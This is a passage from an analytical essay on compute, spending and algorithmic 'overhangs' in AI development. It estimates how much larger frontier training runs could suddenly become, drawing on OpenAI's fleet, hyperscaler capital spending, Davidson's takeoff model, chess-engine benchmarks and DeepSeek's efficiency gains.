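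Some of that work prepares for the large run. Developers do smaller "derisking runs" first, because a fault that appears only at full scale could waste months and hundreds of millions of dollars.

OpenAI isn't unusual in this. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company had released, and found that these runs took about 23% of the research spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. They expected companies behind the frontier to experiment less, since such companies can copy what works, but data from three companies with wide error bars can't settle whether that's true. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run, so the final runs' share of operations is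 probably higher than their share of spending.

By 2025 OpenAI was splitting its compute about equally between research and customers. It had around a billion users and would have to turn some of them away if it used the customers' half for a training run. Using the research half instead would leave a slack ratio of about 4.5, but it would stop nearly all the experiments OpenAI runs to learn how to train its next model.

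### Why OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in method. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on *post-training*, the later stage that teaches the model to behave usefully. Much of post-training now consists of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts it according to how well it did. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make this stage far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using them could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match the performance that previously took $200 million and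 $2 million.

This explains why a smaller run could match GPT-4.5, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new method to a run as large as GPT-4.5's and get a much better model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI would have needed to run more experiments first, and it didn't have enough chips for them or enough tasks to train on. It was also under pressure to release a model soon, since Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming.

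OpenAI also had little slack at the time. Each earlier GPT model had been about a hundred times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to keep up. That would have taken about 100 days on OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024, about 386,000 H100e. In the middle of 2024, GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, a fifth to a half of the roughly 200,000 that OpenAI probably had. By the end of 2025, the same cluster would have been 2% to 6% of the fleet. Most of the slack in the calculation above therefore appeared without any pause during 2025, when the number of chips grew much faster than the size of training runs.

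Epoch AI expected runs to grow again once post-training made up a significant share of the total cost, and warned that scaling "could come back with a vengeance" because more chips were now available for each run. Unlocking larger runs takes more than a decision to train a bigger model, since OpenAI had to learn through experiments how to train one well. If that's typical, a company with a slack ratio of 9 would reach the full ninefold increase in several steps, each with a run of a few months. In the 2023 debate about a pause, one participant guessed that nobody had done a billion-dollar run because returns fall off sharply when a developer scales too far beyond existing models.

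The shift to reinforcement learning also reduces the number of operations a fleet can do. The model must generate many attempts before each adjustment, and chips do this much less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu assume they run at 5% to 20% of their rated speed. If half of a 100-day run went to reinforcement learning at 10% of rated speed, and the rest ran at 30%, the slack ratio for OpenAI would fall from 9 to 6.

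### From overhang to shortage

Steve Newman argues in a May 2026 essay that an overhang drove the AI boom and that the industry has now used much of it up. Most of that overhang was the ability of factories to switch to making AI chips, which is running out. Newman cites a forecast that AI would use most of the world's production of DRAM, the standard computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Laptops and phones had already become more expensive as a result. The usual view is that AI will take most of the world's advanced chipmaking by 2030, and that computing capacity can't keep growing at its present rate after that.

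Newman's other evidence of a shortage comes from chips already in use. AI agents, which work on a task for minutes or hours, use far more compute than a chat does, and a programmer running several can use more in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. Anthropic and other providers tightened their usage limits. The price of renting an H100, a chip by then four years old, began to rise steeply after falling for years. He thinks the shortage could slow AI progress but won't stop it.

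Others reported the same pressure. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes heavy users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, using up their five-hour limits in 20 minutes in late March 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% that year. In late November, The Futurum Group, a technology research firm, reported that a continuing memory shortage had changed which chips consumer-goods companies were ordering.

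It is harder to say how severe the shortage was. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text a large open model could generate on the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long requests typical of agents. Estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, so there was probably enough capacity for chat but possibly not for agents. Demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply about 3.4-fold, and at those rates even a tenfold surplus would be gone in a little over two years. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the models in use are.

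Newman's shortage is compatible with a slack ratio of 9 because the ratio includes every chip a company has, even those serving customers. A shortage makes it more expensive to move those chips to training but doesn't reduce their number. Christiano expected something close to this, with weaker AI systems occupying the hardware before a stronger one arrives. That makes an accidental jump from cheap spare capacity less likely, but it does much less to prevent a sudden jump that a company is determined to pay for.

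### Idle chips and chips that someone could divert

Some chips are idle, mostly because they haven't been installed yet. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running, and if it takes six, about 12 million were. The remaining 4 to 8 million H100e are two to five times OpenAI's whole fleet, but nobody can train on them until the data centres are ready.

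A cluster can also be switched on and still do little useful work. The Information reported, citing someone who had seen an internal memo, that xAI was getting about 11% of the rated speed from around 500,000 Nvidia chips. No company gets close to 100%, so Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* is misleading when it equates this to only 60,000 working chips. It gives 43% to 46% for Meta and Google. At 11%, the company's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done little more than repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days. At 44%, it could have done a run four or five times as large as Grok 4's. Better software would have given the company a sizeable overhang without new hardware, though its engineers would have needed time to write it.

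xAI also had a cluster it didn't need. Tom's Hardware reports that its Colossus 1 data centre may have had more capacity than Grok's users required, and that its mixture of chips suited running models better than training them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100e, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. In a market this tight, somebody will usually pay for idle chips, so a large stock of them is unlikely to last.

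Most of the slack is in chips that a company would have to take from other work. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it closed Sora, its video generator, to free compute. Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* gives the closure as an example of the shortage forcing companies to concentrate. At $2 an hour per H100e, using OpenAI's entire fleet for one 100-day run would take about $8 billion of compute, half its cloud bill for 2025. The lost customers and abandoned experiments would cost more. A company wouldn't do this for a slightly better chatbot, but it might if it thought the run would produce human-level AI or that a rival was about to produce it.

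A company could also reassign the research half of its compute to a larger training run in a day, since it already runs and pays for those chips, and no customer would notice. New data centres take years to plan and build, so research compute is the most plausible source of a sudden increase in the size of training runs.

### Which disclosures would settle it

Developers publish very little of the data needed to calculate the slack ratio. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* describes data on which developers train on which hardware as relatively scarce. Even OpenAI's power figures are ambiguous, because the company didn't say whether they include cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that they do, in which case OpenAI's fleet is smaller than 1.74 million. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from an investor memo by OpenAI,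 which isn't a neutral source on a competitor.

The companies could fix most of this by reporting how many chips of each type they have running, how many are in their largest connected cluster, and how they divide the total among final training runs, experiments and customers. Stock market listings may require them to disclose some of this information. MiniMax and Z.ai revealed their research spending when they listed, and Denain and Wu hoped for more disclosures from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic. But a prospectus reports spending in dollars, and converting dollars to FLOP requires the price per chip-hour and the share of the chips' rated speed that the company achieves.

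The most useful single number for estimating how much larger training runs could be would be the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, with pre-training and reinforcement learning reported separately. When a developer publishes too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI checks whether the model scores as well as ones known to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This method is unreliable when a smaller run can beat a larger one, as GPT-5's did. If Astra used 10²⁷ FLOP, OpenAI could probably have done a run more than ten times larger by the end of 2026. If it used 5 × 10²⁷, the run could have been three or four times larger, and only if OpenAI used all its chips.

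## How fast AI budgets could grow

A developer that already uses all its chips for one training run can scale up further only by spending money on more chips. For years, investors spent far less on AI than they could have, and this gap was the spending overhang. In 2023 the world was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI software and chips, out of a yearly output of about $100 trillion. If investors had come to see AI as more important, they could have multiplied that spending by ten within a few years and still used less than 1% of world output.

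### Davidson's three sources of growth

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to work out how quickly such a change of mind could speed up AI. It starts from a formula:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

The three terms multiply, so their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude a year. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give the split for the previous decade and a forecast for the period in which the share of economic tasks AI can automate rises from 20% to 100%.

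| Orders of magnitude a year | More spending | Cheaper compute | Better algorithms | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous decade | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| From 20% to 100% of tasks | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Spending on the largest training run grew by half an order of magnitude a year, which means it roughly tripled annually. Over ten years that is a hundred-thousandfold increase, which was possible only because the early runs cost so little. If budgets had stayed flat, effective compute would have grown half as fast. Davidson expected spending to matter less later on, because budgets would run into limits while AI systems helped improve algorithms.

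His model assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential once AI can readily do about 6% of the economy's tasks. He guessed that the world's spending on AI compute would then double about every three years, based on chip sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the growth of munitions production in wartime. Developers would also put a much larger share of the world's AI chips into their largest training run. In 2023 he thought this share could grow a thousandfold or more before reaching a cap, but that by 2030 it would have room to grow only tenfold to a hundredfold. By the end of 2025 the remaining room had already shrunk to about a hundredfold, since all the AI chips sold by then could have done a 100-day run about a hundred times larger than Grok 4's.

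This room to grow accounts for many of his fastest takeoffs. He estimated that, without help from AI, effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share was rising and about 0.4 afterwards. If AI that can do everything needs ten thousand times more effective compute than AI that can do 20% of tasks, getting from the 20% level to full capability would take about eight years. If it needs only a hundred times more, developers could get there in two or three years, with much of the increase coming from a larger share of existing chips. The spending overhang is therefore most dangerous if powerful AI turns out to need relatively little additional effective compute.

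### What the largest companies spend now

Spending has since grown much faster than Davidson assumed. Most of it is *capital spending*, which pays for long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips inside them. The largest spenders are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of their accounts, puts their capital spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That is also 84% of their total for 2024, which was therefore about $250 billion. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion, and they plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026.

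Forecasts for 2027 cover different groups of companies, so they aren't directly comparable. Moody's, the credit rating agency, expects more than $1 trillion from the same four plus Oracle and CoreWeave, up from about $800 billion in 2026. JPMorgan expects all AI-related capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion and then level off, according to *Moody's* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The research firm TrendForce forecasts over $1.5 trillion for nine companies, four of them Chinese, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

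The table compares these sums with annual economic output, using round figures of $32 trillion for the United States and $120 trillion for the world in every row.

| Capital spending | Amount | Share of US output | Share of world output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four companies, 2024 | $250 billion | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Four companies, 2025 | $410 billion | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Four companies, 2026 plans | $730 billion | 2.3% | 0.6% |
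| Six companies, 2027 (Moody's) | $1 trillion | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| All AI-related, 2027 (JPMorgan) | $1.4 trillion | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| Nine companies, 2027 (TrendForce) | $1.5 trillion | 4.7% | 1.3% |

Not all of this spending is on AI compute. Amazon also builds warehouses, and Alphabet spends about a third of its infrastructure budget on buildings. The companies also build outside the United States, so the share of US output only gives a sense of scale. Still, the four companies' spending has nearly tripled in two years, doubling about every 16 months.

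### How many doublings are left

In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting model, which Davidson extended, spending on the largest training run rose to about $200 billion, roughly 1% of US output at the time, and then grew by only 3% a year. Davidson raised the ceiling to about 1% of world output, though in his simulations AI could usually do every cognitive task before spending got that high. By the usual estimates, the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, two common historical comparisons, each took about 0.4% of US output in its peak year.

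How much further AI budgets can grow depends on whether one counts all capital spending or only the largest training run. Grok 4's training run would cost about $1 billion, assuming a price of $2 an hour per H100-equivalent and chips running at 30% of their rated speed.

| Ceiling | Amount | Doublings left for the four companies' capital spending | Doublings left for the largest run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
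| Peak of Apollo or Manhattan (0.4% of US output) | $130 billion | None | 7 |
| Cotra's ceiling | $200 billion | None | 7.6 |
| 1% of world output | $1.2 trillion | 0.7 | 10 |

Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, about 0.7% of US output. That is a larger share than either government project used. Total spending could reach 1% of world output in 2027 if it keeps growing at the 2026 rate.

Nobody could buy enough chips to use the overhang of ten doublings for the largest run. At the same price, a 100-day run costing $1.2 trillion would need 250 million H100-equivalents, more than twelve times as many as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Even Cotra's $200 billion run would need about twice the number sold by then. Trying to spend that much on one run would push up chip prices long before the money ran out.

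None of these ceilings is fixed, because how much people invest depends on the returns they expect. Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, and investors who believed that would invest far more than 1%. GATE, an economic model of AI investment, implies that the best investment now would be $25 trillion. Epoch AI calls this result dubious, because investors don't know what the returns will be and a mistaken thousandfold increase would be ruinous. It expects them to scale up about tenfold at a time, checking the returns before continuing. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

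### Where the next dollar comes from

Until recently the largest companies could increase their AI budgets out of spare cash, but that part of the overhang is mostly gone. By Fitzgerald's count, the free cash flow of the four, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026) quotes a Moody's analyst as saying that the six companies' capital spending now exceeds their operating cash flow for the first time, so they are borrowing and issuing shares.

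Moody's thinks most of the large technology companies can carry more debt, but it also counts $2.8 trillion of commitments that its measure of their debt mostly leaves out, including $1 trillion of data centre leases that haven't begun. Shareholders have become less patient. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in October, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

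Lenders are already wary of CoreWeave, the weakest borrower. *הימורים על פשיטת רגל*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that the company's bonds due in 2031 were yielding about 18%, a sign that investors see a serious risk of default. Yet banks were arranging a new $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave at 7% to 7.5%, because chips and a contract with Meta secure it. Companies can still borrow to build data centres for a rich customer, but borrowing for speculative ones is much harder.

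### Why money moves faster than chips

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a lab needs to turn money into working chips at different scales.

| Main constraint | A lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
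| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. This slows growth because the chips arrive later and investors wait longer to see whether the previous step paid off. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute, which would have reached $1 trillion around 2030 if it kept growing about 2.2-fold a year. Accounting for the longer lead times, Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035. The roughly $1 trillion of deals that OpenAI signed in 2025 is therefore a better guide to its ambitions than to its likely compute in 2030.

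The estimate is rough. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI accepts that the extra delay per tenfold step might be only about four months. A government running a crash programme could probably shorten the delay further by paying for stages of the work to overlap. The argument also concerns a lab's total compute, and Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two because labs could give them a larger share of their chips.

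Capital spending has sped up since that estimate, but the delays have become visible. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, though its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. The Moody's analyst said the six companies would have invested more in 2026 if Samsung and SK hynix could have supplied enough memory. Buyers have already reserved almost all the AI memory that factories will make in 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, an Italian article on the Moody's forecast. The article adds that a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Several American projects are therefore planning their own power plants.

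### What extra money buys when supply is fixed

Higher prices account for part of the recent growth in budgets. Meta attributed an earlier increase in its 2026 forecast to "expectations for higher component pricing", according to International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. TrendForce also expects more expensive components to raise the price of AI servers in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). It forecasts that the nine companies will spend 60% more that year. If equipment of the same quality cost 20% more, a figure chosen for illustration, they would get only a third more equipment.

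Much of the difference goes to suppliers. A Korean rating agency expects Samsung and SK hynix to earn nearly 200 trillion won ($152 billion) combined in 2027 even if AI investment slows, up from less than 50 trillion won in 2025.

A single developer can increase its compute faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI had about 9% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, so with enough money it could in principle double its fleet by outbidding smaller customers for rented chips. If every large developer tried this at once, they would bid against one another for the same chips. A spending overhang can therefore produce a sudden jump in one company's compute even when the world's supply is fixed, but its rivals would end up with less.

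A pause would rebuild some of the spending overhang. The six companies took in $644 billion after dividends in the year to June 2026, and if they stopped building data centres, they could save that money or pay off debt. They could resume spending almost immediately after the pause, but a sudden jump would also require factories to have kept making chips.

### Signs that the overhang is used up

The companies currently have more money than suppliers can absorb, so some spending overhang remains. The overhang would be nearly gone if memory makers had unsold output that developers wanted but couldn't raise the money to buy. Rising borrowing costs for Microsoft or Alphabet would be much better evidence of this than CoreWeave's 18%, because the strongest borrowers are the ones who could finance a sudden increase in spending.

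JPMorgan forecasts that spending will level off in 2028. That might happen because companies have borrowed all they can, or because they have lost confidence and chosen to hold back. If they chose to hold back, free cash flow would recover and factories built for the boom would have spare capacity, so the next impressive AI system could make compute grow faster than it is growing now. Moody's expects spending in 2028 and 2029 to depend on whether AI developers can earn enough from their customers. If they can, lenders will have reason to lend more, and 1% of world output will look low as an upper limit on AI spending.

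## How much algorithmic efficiency is waiting to be found or used

A developer that can't buy more chips can still get more out of the ones it has by finding better methods. One way to judge whether such gains form an overhang is to ask how much a method discovered late would have helped researchers ten or twenty years earlier, on the hardware they had. If it would have helped them as much as it helps people now, their machines had unused capacity all along, but if it helps only on modern machines, the old ones had little unused capacity.

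Some methods would have run well on old machines, but nobody could have found or tuned them without a larger computer, so those machines had capacity that no one at the time could use.

### New chess programs on old computers

Chess is a good test of this because it has a long-established rating scale and some old programs still run. In 2020 a LessWrong user called hippke took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and cut its computing power until it played only as well as Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, Stockfish would have reached that level on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. A year later hippke matched the program to old processors more carefully, and *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* moves the date to 1997. Home chess programs of the time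 didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so the overhang was still equal to around ten years of hardware progress.

The test favored the old machines by giving Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 1994 desktop had, according to hippke's comment under *Measuring hardware overhang*. But adapting Stockfish to old processors, which nobody had done, might have made it a few times faster. Modern software also has less of an advantage on the very oldest machines, which can't do much with any program.

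In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a more careful answer that separates software that is simply better from software that suits bigger computers. Suppose a new engine running on 1% of an old computer's power can beat an old engine using all of it, but on a new computer the old engine would need 10,000 times as much power to beat the new one. Then only a hundredfold gain was available on the old hardware, and the other hundredfold comes from adapting to bigger computers.

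*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) compares two versions of Stockfish released about eight years apart. The old version needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one. In a test of only ten games, the new version matched the old one with about a thirtieth of the compute, so hardly any of the gain depended on having a bigger computer. Rebel 6, a program from the mid-1990s, had to examine about 800 times as many positions per move as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. These are gains of about 1.5-fold and 1.3-fold a year, respectively, much slower than the usual estimates for language models.

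Neural networks fit old hardware less well. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a very high rating on a 1990s home computer. That penalty isn't large, but it covers only running the finished network. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that training such a network on twenty-year-old machines would have been implausible. Language models get nearly all their ability from training, so they are more like Leela than like Stockfish.

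In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small network, with fewer than 10,000 parameters, to read handwritten digits. It took three days on a workstation. In 2022 an AI researcher rebuilt the network at the same size with modern training methods. The error rate fell from 4.1% to 1.6%, but training took almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly twelve days in 1989. LeCun's team could have trained it for that long, so there was some algorithmic overhang in 1989. After that, the researcher ran out of easy improvements. Training on seven times as many images lowered the error rate only to 1.25%, and a much better result would have needed a larger network and a faster computer.

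### Discoveries that look late

Many of the methods behind today's models are simple enough that someone could have tried them much earlier, and some people did. Schmidhuber (*Deep Learning*, 2019) says that his laboratory in Munich published many of the field's founding ideas in 1990 and 1991. He has an interest in claiming credit, but if he is even partly right, the ideas existed for decades before most developers used them.

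The *rectified linear unit* is an extreme case. Neural networks apply this rule between layers to turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Nobody needed a computer to think of it, yet it became standard only around 2010. In the rebuilt 1989 network, replacing the original rule with it made no substantial difference by itself. A researcher who tried it in 1989 would probably have given up on it, because it is most useful in networks with many more layers.

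*Residual connections* also help with training deep networks. Each layer adds its output to the signal it receives and passes on the sum, so information survives through a hundred layers. The LSTM, a network design from the 1990s, already used a similar principle, but researchers didn't apply it to networks with hundreds of layers until 2015. A network as small as LeCun's doesn't need residual connections. Earlier researchers could have found them, but didn't have the computing power to train networks deep enough to need them.

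*Attention* lets a model compare each word with the words before it and draw on the relevant ones. The transformer, which appeared in 2017, relies on it almost entirely. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of small sizes and measured how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate that the gap was about 77-fold at the compute levels typical of 2017. A transformer would therefore have helped researchers in 2012, but much less than it helps developers today.

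The best candidate for a real overhang is *reinforcement learning on chains of thought*, which rewards a model for reasoning that leads to correct answers. This can work only if the model already gets some answers right, so researchers needed an expensive pre-trained model both to discover the method and to benefit from it. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and its first reasoning model in September 2024. If GPT-4 was already good enough for the method to work, the tenfold saving in pre-training that the method later allowed went unused for a year and a half.

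The gain also came quickly once developers had the method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale and found that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This is only moderate evidence, since the speed-up appears several months before the first reasoning model. Their method for detecting a speed-up also found one in 38% of simulations that had none.

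### How fast efficiency has been improving

The same scale lets Ho and colleagues estimate how quickly training has become more efficient. They assume that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's score, F is its training compute, k is how much the score rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

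The result depends heavily on k. When more compute raises a model's score only slightly, the formula attributes most of the improvement to better methods. Estimating k from Meta's Llama 2 models gives a fourfold gain per year, while using its Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold gain. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain per year.

Other estimates measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study that Ho also led, found that pre-training efficiency rose about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses that figure and adds another threefold a year for improvements after pre-training, based on an informal estimate by Anthropic. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that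 reached each level of ability with the least compute so far.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations in pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | 6× (range 1–50×) |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Pre-training and later improvements | 3× each, or 9× together |
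| Ho and colleagues | The models with the best methods for their time | 9× (range 3–40×) |
| MIRI | The cheapest models to reach each level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

MIRI's figure is so high partly because it measures *catch-up* progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that someone has already reached. A follower can copy the leader's methods and train on text that the leader's model wrote. Ho and colleagues left out models trained in this way, because much of the compute behind them went into the larger model. Critics of MIRI's estimate add that newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions or been trained to do well on tests. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which raises scores by using more compute on each answer. The post's author thinks it's reasonable to count reasoning as progress, and expects about 20-fold progress over the coming year,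 with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

A catch-up rate helps estimate how soon a small company could repeat what OpenAI has already done, but it is a poor guide to how much further OpenAI could go with the chips it has.

Epoch AI thinks that most of what is called "algorithmic progress" might come from better training data. That would make the overhang harder to use quickly, since good data takes money and compute to produce, and a developer can't get it just by reading a paper.

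### Gains that appear only at large scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. To find out where the gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold because some improvements overlap. Including published estimates for better data and other methods they couldn't test brought the total to about 76-fold.

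They think the missing gains appear only at larger scales. When they extended their measurements to the compute that notable models used in 2023, the total gain came to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from the Chinchilla rule, a better rule for how much training data to use with a model of a given size. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny training run, better algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold over the period, while hardware improved about 32-fold in ten years.

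These results disagree with the 2024 study, which found negligible gains from scale-dependent methods. That study relied on records of existing models, in which compute and methods had improved together, making their effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues separated them by experiment, but their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and the 3,360-fold figure requires a very long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs than transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the experimental results some independent support. It puts the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale and finds that some scale-dependent methods did nothing for small models or made them worse.

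*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes most efficiency gains to many small changes that add up. If that's right, an algorithmic overhang would probably come into use gradually, because no single discovery would provide much of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues find long periods of small refinements with occasional large changes of design, which would make a sudden gain more likely.

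Methods whose benefit depends on scale also make a rate of progress hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with the same design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage increases with size, but it doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Rapid measured progress since 2012 therefore doesn't rule out that very few unused methods are left.

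*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this in a formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, since T is still smaller, but raising T to 100 increases capability a hundredfold. In a world like this, an AI system that discovered much better algorithms would need more chips before those algorithms were of much use, and the algorithmic overhang on existing hardware would be close to zero.

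The same work offers another explanation. Developers were increasing compute throughout this period, so they may have looked for methods that worked well at large scale and ignored ones that would have helped small models. Christiano wanted to measure this effect in chess. If this effect explains the pattern, many methods that would work on modest hardware may still be undiscovered, because few people had a strong reason to look for them. That would help a developer cut off from new chips, and it would be closer to the future Byrnes expects.

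### DeepSeek's two models

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that performed about as well as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. By the companies' own accounts, V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours and Llama's took about 31 million, on chips with the same rated speed. DeepSeek estimated that its run cost under $6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

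Several techniques contributed to the saving. V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a network that uses only part of itself for each word, in this case about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits instead of 16 and compressed the information that attention keeps in memory. None of these ideas was entirely new. Using published estimates, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixtures of experts at about a factor of two, so the saving must have come from combining several methods with careful engineering.

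V3's efficiency gain looks more unusual against Llama 3.1 than against GPT-4. Its elevenfold saving over Llama 3.1, which came out five months earlier, is far more than any of the estimated trends would predict, since even 60-fold a year gives only about 5.5-fold in that time. But Llama 3.1 was easy to beat on efficiency because Meta had chosen a simple design without a mixture of experts. At 16 bits and 30% of the chips' rated speed, V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a seventh of the total for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. A gain of threefold a year would also give about sevenfold over that time. V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so its real gain was larger, but it was probably much nearer the trend than the comparison with Llama suggests.

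Epoch AI uses DeepSeek-V3 as a real-world example when it asks whether AI could keep improving with a fixed amount of compute. V3 shows that a company with limited chips could catch up with models that others had trained at greater cost. It is weaker evidence that the same company could have moved well ahead of them.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, gave other developers access to a different kind of overhang. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to its V3 model, and it published the method. OpenAI had released a reasoning model four months earlier but kept its methods secret. After R1, any developer with a strong enough model could try the published method without having to discover it.

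Leading companies may have other efficiency gains that their competitors can't use. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) lists secret algorithms, private data, and improvements that work only with one company's combination of models and hardware. A leak could spread an algorithm within days. Data would be harder to steal and use, and an improvement that fits only OpenAI's systems would help other companies little.

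### How much room is left

Human learning is the usual evidence that large gains in algorithmic efficiency remain to be found. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a middling guess among estimates that differ by several orders of magnitude, then a person becomes an expert in thirty years, or about a billion seconds, with around 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, closing that gap would take about three and a half years. At threefold a year, it would take between five and six.

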